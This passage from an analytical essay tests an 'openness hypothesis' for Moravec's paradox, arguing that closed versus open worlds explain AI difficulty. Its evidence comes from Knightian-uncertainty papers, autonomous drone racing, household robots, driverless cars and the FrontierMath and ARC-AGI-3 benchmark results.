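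Using the raw camera image as the state doesn't solve the problem. An image of a million points, each with 256 levels of brightness, has 256^1,000,000 possible values. These include every picture of a glove in a tray, but the designer still doesn't know what will happen after each image or how good the result will be. A trained network will choose an action for any picture, but Joel Lehman and colleagues argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that there is no theoretical reason to expect a sensible choice when the picture is very different from anything in training.

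Researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. Partially observable processes allow for hidden information, Markov games for several agents, and bounded-parameter processes for probabilities known only within a range. The robot's designer could specify, for example, that a grasp works between 90% and 97% of the time. Lehman and colleagues object that nearly all such versions still require a researcher to quantify how the future might differ from the present. The range for the grasp covers a worn gripper but not a glove. They make the same objection to training methods that add random noise to what an agent sees, because a new kind of vehicle on the road is not a random variation on familiar input.

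Samothrakis and colleagues propose dropping the assumption altogether. They define a "game of Knightian uncertainty" as one whose transitions, rewards, actions and observations can change abruptly at any point. In the middle of a chess game, the rook might start moving like a bishop. They suggest training agents on ordinary chess and testing them first on variants, such as chess with a shuffled starting position, and then on poker or backgammon after only five to ten demonstration games. The paper reports no results. Whoever runs the test also has to choose the games, and if developers then trained agents on thousands of such switches, the agents would be in a larger closed world. Meta-learning trains a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones faster, but Lehman and colleagues similarly argue that the researcher still specifies the range of tasks.

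None of this proves that a system trained in a closed world must fail in an open one. A Markov decision process describes the problem that training is meant to solve, but the resulting policy may also do well on problems that nobody described. Experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

### The unknown mushroom

Lehman and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary agent that decides whether to eat mushrooms. It has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by their thickness and cap size. It then comes across a species that wasn't in its training data but has measurements similar to those of edible mushrooms. The network interpolates, treating the new species like known ones with similar measurements, and the agent eats the mushroom. A sensible agent would leave it alone, because the species is unfamiliar and eating it could be fatal.

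Making the penalty for death very large wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose that eating an edible mushroom earns a reward of 1, eating a deadly one costs 1,000, and walking away earns 0. If the network gives a 99.99% probability that the new mushroom is edible, the expected reward for eating it is:

0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 1,000 ≈ 0.90

This is more than 0, so the agent eats the mushroom. But the 99.99% is only reliable if the mushroom comes from the same population as those in training. If one in a hundred unfamiliar species with these measurements is deadly, the expected reward is 0.99 − 10, or about −9. The agent weighed the danger correctly but made the wrong choice because it used the wrong probability.

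One remedy is to have the system reject whatever it doesn't recognise. Classifiers usually divide 100% of their confidence among the categories they know, with no option for "none of these". A simple method that Zhu and colleagues describe rejects an input if no category's probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 95%, it would accept this mushroom. Another method, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to spread its confidence evenly over its categories when given examples from outside them. Classifiers trained this way can also detect kinds of unfamiliar input that were absent from their training, although they often become worse at detecting their own errors on familiar inputs.

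Lehman and colleagues reply that an agent can detect something new without knowing how to respond to it. The mushroom is an easy case because the agent can walk away. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a car should slow down or stop for an object it doesn't recognise, and that a diagnostic program should refer the patient to a doctor. But stopping is less safe on a motorway, and a doctor may not be available.

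The example also depends on the agent having only two measurements. If the new mushroom falls in the middle of the edible ones on both, a person with the same two numbers would have no reason to be suspicious either. People notice an unfamiliar species by its colour, smell or gills, and many have also heard that they shouldn't eat mushrooms they can't identify. That advice appears many times in a language model's training text. Lehman and colleagues accept that models may learn something about unforeseen dangers from text, but consider it an open question how much this helps. The mushroom example illustrates how interpolation can go wrong, but it isn't an experiment, so it doesn't measure how often current systems make such mistakes.

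### The openness hypothesis

Moravec's examples, checkers and moving around a room, fit a division between closed and open worlds as well as they fit one between mind and body. An ordinary room is an open world because it contains furniture, pets and people that nobody described to the robot. The openness hypothesis is that the division between closed and open worlds explains Moravec's pattern better than the mind-body division does.

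Moravec's 1978 list of hard tasks already included common sense reasoning, which needs no body but has to deal with whatever comes up. This is some early evidence that open-endedness makes tasks hard for AI. Narayanan similarly writes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that, after five or six decades of evidence, how easy a skill such as reasoning is for AI can depend greatly on whether the domain is closed or open. He says many researchers wrongly generalise from chess to scientific research or running a company.

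To decide between the two explanations, researchers need tasks on which they disagree:

| | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| Physical task | Factory cell | City driving |
| Desk task | Chess | Legal advice |

Both explanations predict that chess will be easy for machines and city driving hard. Their predictions differ for closed physical tasks, such as work in a factory cell, and open desk tasks, such as legal advice, so these tasks can test the openness hypothesis. If openness is what matters, the factory work should be easy and the legal advice hard, whereas an explanation based on the division between mind and body predicts the opposite.

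Some results described earlier count against the simplest version of this hypothesis. Picking up blocks from a bare tabletop is about as closed as a physical task can be, yet the robot arms of the mid-1960s were unreliable at it. Counting the loops in a tangle is also a closed task, and leading models failed at it in 2026. Computing power and the difficulty of perception clearly matter too. Openness could still explain more of the pattern than the presence of a body does.

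The two tests also have to account for differences in training data. Developers can usually simulate a closed world and let a system practise millions of times, so success there may be due to the amount of practice. Ideally, researchers would compare closed and open tasks for which machines have had similar amounts of training. They could also make a single task more open while keeping the physical skill roughly the same. For example, the same robot arm could handle the same parts, first in fixed positions and then with unfamiliar objects mixed in and people moving the tray.

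Engineers can also make a physical task easier by closing its world. If difficulty means engineering effort, as it did for Moravec in 1988, that work counts toward the task's difficulty. For example, a robot that can pick up a part only from a specially built tray relies partly on the hard work of the tray's designer.

Moravec's paradox compares machines with people, so openness can explain it only if it hurts machines more. Share prices depend on events nobody foresaw, and people and machines both predict prices badly. In a January 2025 paper, Lehman and colleagues argue that people cope better with openness. People who learned to drive in the United States manage in Britain, if uncomfortably, but the paper calls it "exceedingly ambitious" to expect this of a driverless car trained only on American data. It doesn't describe a trial, however. Any designer could also have anticipated driving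 on the left, and American visitors have usually been told about it. A better example from the paper is that driverless cars have had trouble with traffic lights being carried on a trailer, which a person immediately recognises as cargo.

### Friedman's objection

The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction. In a passage that Lehman and colleagues quote, he wrote that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". One argument for this is that the bets people are willing to make reveal the probabilities they assign. Suppose someone would pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if a factory extension fails. We can then treat that person as giving failure a probability of about 20%, however unusual the factory is.

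Lehman and colleagues reply that nobody can bet on an event they can't conceive of. They ask how a caveman could estimate the year in which someone would invent the graphics processor. Friedman's defenders could answer that the caveman can still give a probability to "something I haven't thought of", and sometimes there is even a good way to estimate it. A method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind:

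chance of something new ≈ n₁ / N

Here N is the number of observations so far and n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If a fleet of cars has recorded 10,000 unusual events, and 200 kinds have occurred only once, about 2% of future unusual events should be of a kind the fleet has never recorded.

We can estimate a probability even when the list of outcomes is incomplete, which supports Friedman's view. But the estimate assumes a stable distribution, and it doesn't indicate what the new event will be or what to do about it. Lehman and colleagues point out that some choices are still better than others. For example, carrying more fuel than a flight needs helps in many kinds of emergency. Friedman could accept this and treat the spare fuel as insurance against a small probability of trouble.

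Knight conceded much of this. He wrote that when only a single case is at stake, people act on their best estimate whether or not the uncertainty is measurable. The openness hypothesis can hold even if Friedman is right about this, because it requires only that designers leave situations out and that machines cope with the omissions worse than people do. Even Savage, whose theory shows how a consistent person's choices imply probabilities, thought that nobody could work through every possibility in advance.

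### Whether "open" just means "hard for machines"

A more serious worry is that people call a task open only because machines fail at it. Once a program succeeds, they can say that the task had fixed patterns and was closed all along. The hypothesis would then be true by definition and couldn't predict anything. Simon's point that the boundary is vague makes it easier to reclassify tasks in this way.

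The solution is to score tasks on properties such as the six above before looking at how machines perform, preferably using raters who don't know the results. These properties belong to the task and don't depend on the machine. For example, courts can change how they interpret a law whether or not any program gives legal advice.

With this scoring, the hypothesis can turn out to be wrong, and it seems to be wrong in at least one important case, ordinary conversation. Conversation is open by most of the six properties. People can bring up anything, invent words, leave out what they know, and change what they say in response to the answer. Yet language models converse fluently. Lehman and colleagues raise the same problem when they ask why such models are useful in so many open-world situations if Knightian uncertainty matters so much. A defender of the hypothesis has to count conversation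 as evidence against it or explain why it is easier for a model than the scores suggest. One possible explanation is that a poor reply usually does little harm and the user can ask again.

### Whether broad training makes the unfamiliar familiar

The most common explanation for the success of language models is that they have trained on so much data that little is new to them. A situation that no designer listed may still resemble thousands of situations that people have written about. On this view, more data will solve the problem of openness.

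Lehman and colleagues accept much of this. They describe a lot of language-based behaviour as interpolation in a highly abstract space, and they think models may not need to handle Knightian uncertainty in most business-as-usual situations. But they give two reasons for thinking that more data alone won't be enough.

They point first to the failures that remained in January 2025. Users kept finding new prompts that got around models' safety training, and models had until recently struggled with the ARC puzzles, which Chollet designed to require skills that training data barely covers. The evidence from ARC has weakened considerably since then. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions on the games of ARC-AGI-3, where the best model had scored about 0.5% in March. These scores don't show whether the improvement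 came from broader training, practice on similar games or better reasoning during the test, but they make it risky to base an argument on what models currently can't do.

Their other reason, which doesn't depend on current failures, is that billions of people keep producing new products, laws, fashions and ways of cheating, and some do so in response to the models themselves. In a stable world, collecting more data will eventually make n₁ / N in Good's formula very small. If people keep adding new kinds of event, the fraction may never get close to zero, and past data may underestimate how much will be new next year. No set of lung scans from 2018, however large, could have included a case of COVID-19.

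Doctors in early 2020 had never seen COVID-19, so they had to work from what they knew about other infections. A broadly trained model can try to do the same. More data helps in two ways, by making fewer situations new and by giving the system more to reason from when one is. Lehman and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because systems currently train on a large collection of situations all mixed together. They contrast this with meeting new problems one after another over a lifetime and getting better at recognising and handling the unfamiliar. A fair test would have to last long enough for the world to change in ways that neither the developers nor the testers had planned.

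## Physical tasks in controlled and uncontrolled settings

The openness hypothesis predicts that a physical task becomes easy for machines once someone has fixed its rules, objects and surroundings. Factories provide the longest record of this. In 1961, General Motors installed an industrial robot, the Unimate, at a plant in New Jersey to lift hot castings out of a die-casting machine. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, now counts more than four million robots in the world's factories. A modern robot arm can return to within a few hundredths of a millimetre of the same point thousands of times a day.

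The Unimate succeeded at a time when laboratory arms still handled blocks poorly, because it didn't have to locate anything. It replayed a stored series of positions, and if a casting had been out of place, it would have closed its gripper on empty air. Factories therefore support the prediction, but mostly because engineers keep every part in place, which removes perception from the task. A better test would use a closed environment but still require the machine to see and react.

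### Drone racing

Drone racing comes close to such a test. Competitors fly small four-rotor drones through a series of gates at up to 100 km/h, and human pilots wear goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. The course and rules are fixed, and timing shows who was faster. But an autonomous drone has to work out where it is from blurred images and correct its course within a fraction of a second.

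*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes Swift, the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots in head-to-head races. Swift finds the corners of the gates in its camera image, compares them with a map of the track, and combines the result with motion-sensor readings to estimate its position, speed and orientation. A small neural network turns this estimate into commands for thrust and rotation.

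The network learned to fly in a simulator through reinforcement learning. It earned most of its reward by getting closer to the next gate, and some by keeping that gate in view. Flying away from the gate reduced its reward. The simulator didn't match reality exactly, so the researchers flew the drone around the real track while external cameras recorded its true position. They measured how its sensor readings and movements differed from the simulation, added these differences to the simulator, and trained the network further. Swift had therefore practised on a close copy of the course it would race on.

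The track had seven gates and a lap of 75 metres. Three champions practised on it for a week and then raced Swift 25 times in total. Swift won 15 races, beating each champion more often than it lost to them. It lost four races by colliding with the opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower. If the two sides were evenly matched, Swift would still win at least 15 of 25 races about 21% of the time, so the races show that it was at the champions' level but not that it was better. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, although its camera took only a quarter as many pictures a second as theirs.

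A team from Delft University of Technology raced without some of Swift's advantages at a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers supplied the drone, allowed one ordinary camera and a motion sensor, and banned external tracking and precise measurement of the track. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* says the drone had no preloaded map of the course, but *MonoRace* describes a flight plan containing a map of the gates.

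The Delft drone won a knockout tournament against three human world champions. Its fastest time for two laps was 16.56 seconds, while the fastest human time in the knockout results was 19.14 seconds. The results are less one-sided than the times suggest, because they depend heavily on who crashed. None of its three opponents recorded a finishing time against it, and the drone didn't record one in the final either. Two other teams' drones failed to finish their quarter-finals and lost to people.

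A human pilot beat the autonomous drone at the next championship, in January 2026. According to the organisers' press release, ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), the world champion MinChan Kim and the drone of TII Racing, a team from an Abu Dhabi research institute, were tied at four wins each in a best-of-nine final. In the last race the drone hit a gate and couldn't recover. It had earlier set the fastest lap of the championship, at 12.032 seconds.

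### Changes to the course

If the openness hypothesis is right, these systems should also do worse when the conditions of a race change. Swift's vision relied on the track looking as it had during training, so a change in lighting could make it fail. Lighting was still a problem in January 2026. In Khaleej Times' Arabic report *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي*, a senior researcher on the team opposing Kim explains that unfamiliar lighting can affect the camera. She thought Kim's main advantage was that he could crash and carry on. The Delft drone has a different weakness, since it locates gates by their straight edges and corners. Bahnam and colleagues note that people adapt to gates of other shapes without training.

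Changing the layout shows more clearly what a policy has learned. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) tested policies that had each trained on a single track. When the researchers added a gate on a drone's usual path, the drone crashed, even though it could have flown through without changing course. A policy moved to another track turned the wrong way at the first gate because the first turn in training had gone that way. These policies seem to have memorised a sequence of views and movements.

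Practice on varied courses helps with this. The same researchers trained one policy on many computer-generated tracks, and it could then race at high speed on tracks it had never seen. The kind of variety mattered. The best score fell by half when they placed practice gates at random instead of along smooth curves. Practice with one kind of variation also doesn't prepare a policy for another. The policy in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) could avoid randomly placed obstacles but failed on new track layouts. According to *Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026), competition teams spend days to weeks preparing for each configuration.

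Human pilots also rehearse. Swift's opponents had a week of practice, and Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, notes that Kim knew the course by heart. But pilots can decide on each lap how hard to push, whereas Swift always flew for the fastest expected time.

Some policies cope with conditions outside their training. Bahnam and colleagues varied the simulated drone's physical properties, such as its drag and motor response, often by 40% or 50%. On the fastest real lap, the forces on the drone at times exceeded the 30% range they used for evaluation, but it stayed stable. During another flight, interference ruined 75% of the camera images, and the drone flew more than 25 metres without a usable one. It passed through one gate before crashing into the next.

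### Other drones on the track

Neither Swift nor the Delft drone could detect opponents. In a race between four autonomous drones in 2025, the Delft drone started fast, caught up with the slower drones and flew into one of them. In a similar race in January 2026, according to Khaleej Times, two of the four drones hit gates almost immediately, a third spun off course, and only one finished.

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated races between four identical drones that had trained alone. There was an 85% chance of a collision at the first gate because the drones all chose the same line. Drones that had trained together avoided one another almost perfectly, but when each policy raced against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average because they had learned the habits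 of their training partners.

The most successful method trained each drone against a large and changing set of opponents, including old versions of itself and drones that ignored the others. When four drones raced, they completed about 90% of the race on average and were only 0.03 seconds a lap slower than drones that had trained alone. When eight raced, twice as many as in training, they completed 56% on average.

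On a real track, these drones also raced Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. The drones finished all five one-on-one races. Schaepper completed 53% of the distance on average, although he had finished all ten of his solo trials. He usually crashed while trying to catch up. So machines can sometimes beat opponents who adapt, as poker had already shown. However, a motion-capture system gave the drones every competitor's position, which removed much of the perception problem.

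### Household tasks

Homes lack most of what makes a racetrack predictable. The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a set of everyday challenges for robots, with bronze, silver and gold tasks in five events, and a San Francisco company took them on. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes its best result in each event:

| Event | Best task completed | Medal |
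|---|---|---|
| Doors | Going through a self-closing door with a lever handle | Gold |
| Laundry | Turning a sock inside out | Silver |
| Tools | Using a key | Gold |
| Fingertips | Picking up imitation dog mess with a bag | Silver |
| Wet hands | Washing a greasy pan | Gold |

The robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, which ruled out the gold task in laundry. The robot could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which broke the rules. The company also changed some of Holson's tasks slightly. For example, the robot picked the key up from a table instead of taking it from a person, as in the original.

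The average success rate was 52%, and the robots got 72% of the way through the tasks on average. A robot can often fail a task with several steps even if each step usually works. If it completes each of five steps 88% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole task 0.88⁵ ≈ 53% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it would need to complete each step about 99.8% of the time.

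For most tasks, the company collected less than nine hours of data to adapt its existing model, which had already trained on many other robot tasks. It also adapted a standard model that had trained on images and text but not on robot tasks. That model completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress. This is good evidence that training on some physical tasks helps a model learn others, although the company has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

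A robot that succeeds where it has practised may still fail in an unfamiliar kitchen. Physical Intelligence addressed this problem in April 2025 with π0.5, a model for a mobile robot that tidies kitchens and bedrooms in homes it hasn't seen. The company reported that after training in about 100 environments, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a version trained in that home. Broader training may therefore remove part of the difficulty of unfamiliar rooms, as it did with unfamiliar racetracks. But the new homes contained ordinary furniture and the model had practised the tasks, so the trials tested new surroundings more than new kinds of event.

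In March 2026, Physical Intelligence introduced a form of memory that lets its robots carry out tasks lasting more than ten minutes. Its model π0.7, from later that year, can direct robots to do things they were never explicitly trained to do, according to OODA Loop's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can*. The company calls this an early step. Handling new tasks and handling new rooms are separate abilities, and a useful household robot would need both at once.

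### Touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks robots lack touch data, which he considers more basic than experience of many rooms. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that they can't learn to use their hands from videos of people, because a video doesn't record what the hands feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of the most sensitive kind. He described an experiment in which a person picks up a match and lights it in a few seconds, but takes several times as long after an anaesthetic numbs their fingertips, even though they can still see the match.

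Holson had expected touch to matter too. He chose the peanut butter and window-cleaning tasks because he thought they needed force feedback, and the key and sock tasks because he thought they needed hands with many fingers. In a comment reprinted in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, he admits he was wrong, since the robots did them with cameras and simple pincers.

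The robots succeeded about half the time without a sense of touch, which counts against the claim that robots need touch to do such tasks at all. The person with numb fingers also lit the match eventually. But nobody knows how many of the robots' failures touch would have prevented. The missing experiment would give the same robot the same amount of practice with and without touch sensors, and compare how often it succeeds and how long it takes.

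### The shortage of robot data

In 2025, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train large language models. At 240 words a minute, day and night, that is roughly 12.6 trillion words. There is no comparable record of robots handling objects, a shortage Goldberg called the "100,000-year data gap" in robotics.

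Developers are trying to build a large dataset of physical tasks. In November 2025, Generalist AI said it had 270,000 hours of data on physical manipulation, or about 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, reaching 100,000 years would take roughly 1,700 more years, though companies can collect data faster by adding robots and people. Because an hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of washing up, the comparison indicates how large the shortage might be but doesn't measure how much data robots need.

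Physical Intelligence attributes Moravec's paradox mainly to a scarcity of training data. The company argues that a robot trained on enough variety can learn each new task from a few hours of data, so it doesn't need examples of everything. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough to sell, then letting them collect data while they work.

The shortage of data and the lack of touch are compatible explanations, because a robot without touch sensors can't record touch. If Brooks is right, collecting more video would still omit the most important information. But the improvement from no completed tasks to 52% shows that data without touch can still improve robots' performance substantially.

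### Driverless cars

Roads are less controlled than a factory but more controlled than a home. They have markings, signs and laws, and a company can choose which streets its self-driving cars use. But it can't control pedestrians or other drivers, and *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* mentions cars that had trouble with something as harmless as a moving plastic bag.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, has made city driving a more controlled task. It maps an area in detail before carrying passengers there, limits where the cars go, and employs remote staff who can help when a car can't work out what to do. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. Its cars now drive well enough that city driving looks fairly easy for machines, but reaching that point was a very hard engineering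 problem.

Lehman and colleagues doubted in January 2025 that a car trained only in the United States could drive in Britain without retraining. Waymo announced that October that it would bring its cars to London, beginning with trained staff behind the wheel. In Tokyo, local taxi drivers had likewise first driven its cars by hand to gather information about the streets. This preparation is sensible, but it means Waymo's expansion doesn't test what its cars could do without it.

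Wayve, a London company, uses a neural network that learns to drive from examples and doesn't need detailed maps. When it expanded from Britain to the United States, by its own account, its system needed 500 hours of American driving, collected over eight weeks, to drive as well there as in Britain. That is very little for a machine, and it suggests that a driving system doesn't have to start again when it crosses the Atlantic. But someone who drives for an hour a day would take 16 months to drive that much, and British visitors to America drive hire cars as soon as they arrive. The gap between people and machines that Lehman and colleagues described is real, though retraining can close it with relatively little driving.

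### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and in the road, some blocking traffic, and the company suspended its service until the next day.

Waymo's engineers had anticipated broken traffic lights. The company said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm what they should do. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

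Suppose a company runs 800 driverless cars, each car asks for human help once every ten hours, and each request takes a minute. That makes 80 requests an hour, which two people can handle. If a power cut leads each car to ask every ten minutes, there are 4,800 requests an hour, and the company needs at least 80 people.

The company had prepared its cars for dark signals, but not for so many at once. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar mistake before the financial crisis of 2007, when lenders assumed that large numbers of risky borrowers wouldn't default together. The power cut is only a modest example of open-endedness, because anyone could have foreseen a blackout in a city. But it shows that testing cars one at a time can miss a failure of the whole fleet. Human drivers also had to cope with dark junctions, but unlike the cars, they didn't all depend on the same small group of people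 for advice.

### Difficulties in controlled settings

Some physical tasks remain difficult even in controlled settings. Factories tightly control their lighting, parts and layout, yet people still do much of the work of sewing clothes and fitting bundles of wire into cars. Unlike a metal casting, which keeps its shape when a robot grips it, cloth and cable bend, slip and tangle, so each movement changes the object before the robot makes the next one. The sock in the Robot Olympics would pose the same problem even if nobody ever moved the table or changed the light.

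How easy a task is in a closed setting also depends on the human standard the machine has to meet. NTU (2026), a university in Singapore, reports that full-sized driverless cars in a racing league cut their gap to a professional driver from about 10 seconds a lap in 2024 to 1.58 seconds in 2025. A track is far more closed than a city street, where driverless taxis already carry passengers. But a racing car has to match an expert at the limit of its tyres' grip, while a taxi only has to drive safely at ordinary speeds.

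Machines pushed to their physical limits also fail for reasons that have little to do with unforeseen events. The controller that won the time trial in Abu Dhabi completed five of seven flights, and crashed in the other two because hard turns overloaded the motion sensor. Bahnam and colleagues corrected for this in software, and the next three flights succeeded. A slower, more cautious controller completed 38 of its 43 flights.

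The successes and failures in controlled settings may differ mainly in how easily developers can simulate the task. A drone in the air responds to a few forces that a computer can calculate quickly, so a policy can crash millions of times in a simulator as it learns. Simulating a greasy sponge or a sock that folds over a gripper takes much more computation and is less accurate, so robots have to learn more from slow practice on real objects. This difference would explain why drones raced at champion level before robots could reliably do laundry, without invoking evolution or the number of surprises in a home. To separate the effect of simulation from that of an open-ended environment, researchers could have robots handle soft objects on a bare table, with nothing else changing, and see whether better simulators alone made them reliable.

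## Desk tasks with and without fixed rules

The openness hypothesis also predicts that work that doesn't require a body will be hard for machines in an open setting. Researchers can test this with desk tasks that have progressively looser rules, from solving a mathematics problem with one right answer to running a shop whose customers may ask for anything.

### Mathematics problems with fixed answers

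FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Its hardest group, Tier 4, contains research-level problems, but each has a definite answer that a program can check, and the problem doesn't change while the model works on it. When Epoch AI released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 (OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* gives the score as 98%). That month, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Astra had then solved the last problem still unsolved by AI, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer separate the best models.

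The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the same share of the original Tier 4 problems had wrong answers in the answer key, a perfect model would still have scored 58%, so faulty problems can't explain most of the rise from 5%.

Success in mathematics, like success at chess, fits both the openness hypothesis and the mind-body explanation. It also fits Wei's claim about training on verifiable rewards. Desk tasks whose rules are hidden, incomplete or may change are a better test of these explanations.

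### Changing the rules of a familiar game

One way to open up a closed game is to change its rules after the players have settled on their strategies, much as Samothrakis and colleagues had proposed. Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) did this in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* with 30 strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma and ten for two-player Texas Hold'em. All were fixed programs, such as "match any bet". Some reacted to the opponent's moves, but none could learn that the rules had changed.

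In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, both get 6 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets nothing. Each pair played 100 rounds, so a player could punish or reward the other's earlier moves. The researchers changed the payoffs in 20 ways. Multiplying them all by 100 made no difference. Another gave 15,200 points to a player who cooperated while the other defected, and 1,110 to the defector, which favoured cooperative strategies.

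The players that always cooperated or always defected were the most sensitive to such changes, with average scores ranging from about 0.35 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, varied much less. This steadiness is less impressive because the scores compare the two players with each other. A player that copies its opponent can be the lone cooperator at most one round more often than it is the lone defector, so the two finish nearly level whatever the payoffs are.

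For each change, the researchers also measured its overall impact:

impact = average of |score after the change − score before it|

They took this average over every pairing of strategies. In poker, where the score was a player's share of the money, making the players swap hands before the showdown had an impact of about 0.09. Allowing only "all-in" or "fold" once the first three shared cards were on the table had an impact of about 0.07. Reordering the value of the hands, so that a high card might beat a full house, had a smaller impact. The player that chose its moves at random scored best on the researchers' measure of robustness because it had no strategy that the new rules could disrupt.

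The study therefore measures how much a change hurts players who can't notice it. It provides no evidence about systems that learn. Kejriwal and colleagues name language models as a next step. The study also shows that steady scores are a poor sign of adaptation, because players can get them by copying or playing at random.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests whether a system can work out the rules of a game for itself. It has 135 games, 110 of them private. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and either presses one of a few keys or selects a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require combining what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar pictures. Nothing moves until the player acts,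 so quick reactions don't help.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the AI takes:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions a typical successful human tester needed on first seeing the level, and a is the number the AI needed. The ratio h/a is capped at 1.15. An AI that takes 20 actions where a person took 10 scores 25%. A run ends if the AI uses five times the human number, when finishing the level would score only 4%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores nothing.

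The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by people, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. Many testers failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. An AI that finished every level just inside the action limit would have scored 4%, so the models must have failed most of the levels, not just finished them slowly. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September under the same standard conditions.

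Astra also took a second version of the test, with more help in managing its memory, and scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it wrote itself notes in shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves it still had to make. In one run with the memory help, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected even successful machines to need much more exploration than people, which proved wrong for Astra. Astra was still far more expensive than the human testers. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a bonus for finishing.

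### The gap between 62.7% and 99.9%

The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. Here the harness shows the model each grid, submits its move, and determines how much of the earlier history the model can see. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed the history when it grew too long.

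OpenAI had pointed out the problem in July. Its researchers noticed that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each move. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth.

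Neither change gives the model any information about a game's rules. The gap therefore suggests that Astra could already work out most of the rules under standard conditions but had trouble retaining what it learned. Its results at different reasoning settings fit this explanation. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score on the standard harness, which it achieved at maximum reasoning effort.

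Which score matters depends on the comparison. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's July results by saying it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair. ARC Prize also believes that a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. The adapter seems fairer for comparing machines with people, because the human testers could remember their earlier moves.

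Comparing scores across the two harnesses exaggerates the speed of progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the outlet's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness. On the same harness, scores rose from 0.50% in March to 62.7% in September. Nobody has published what the March models would have scored with better memory.

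A harness can also help by supplying part of the strategy. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on other games. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The strategy people had built into the harness worked only where it happened to fit. The Provider Adapter contains no such strategy.

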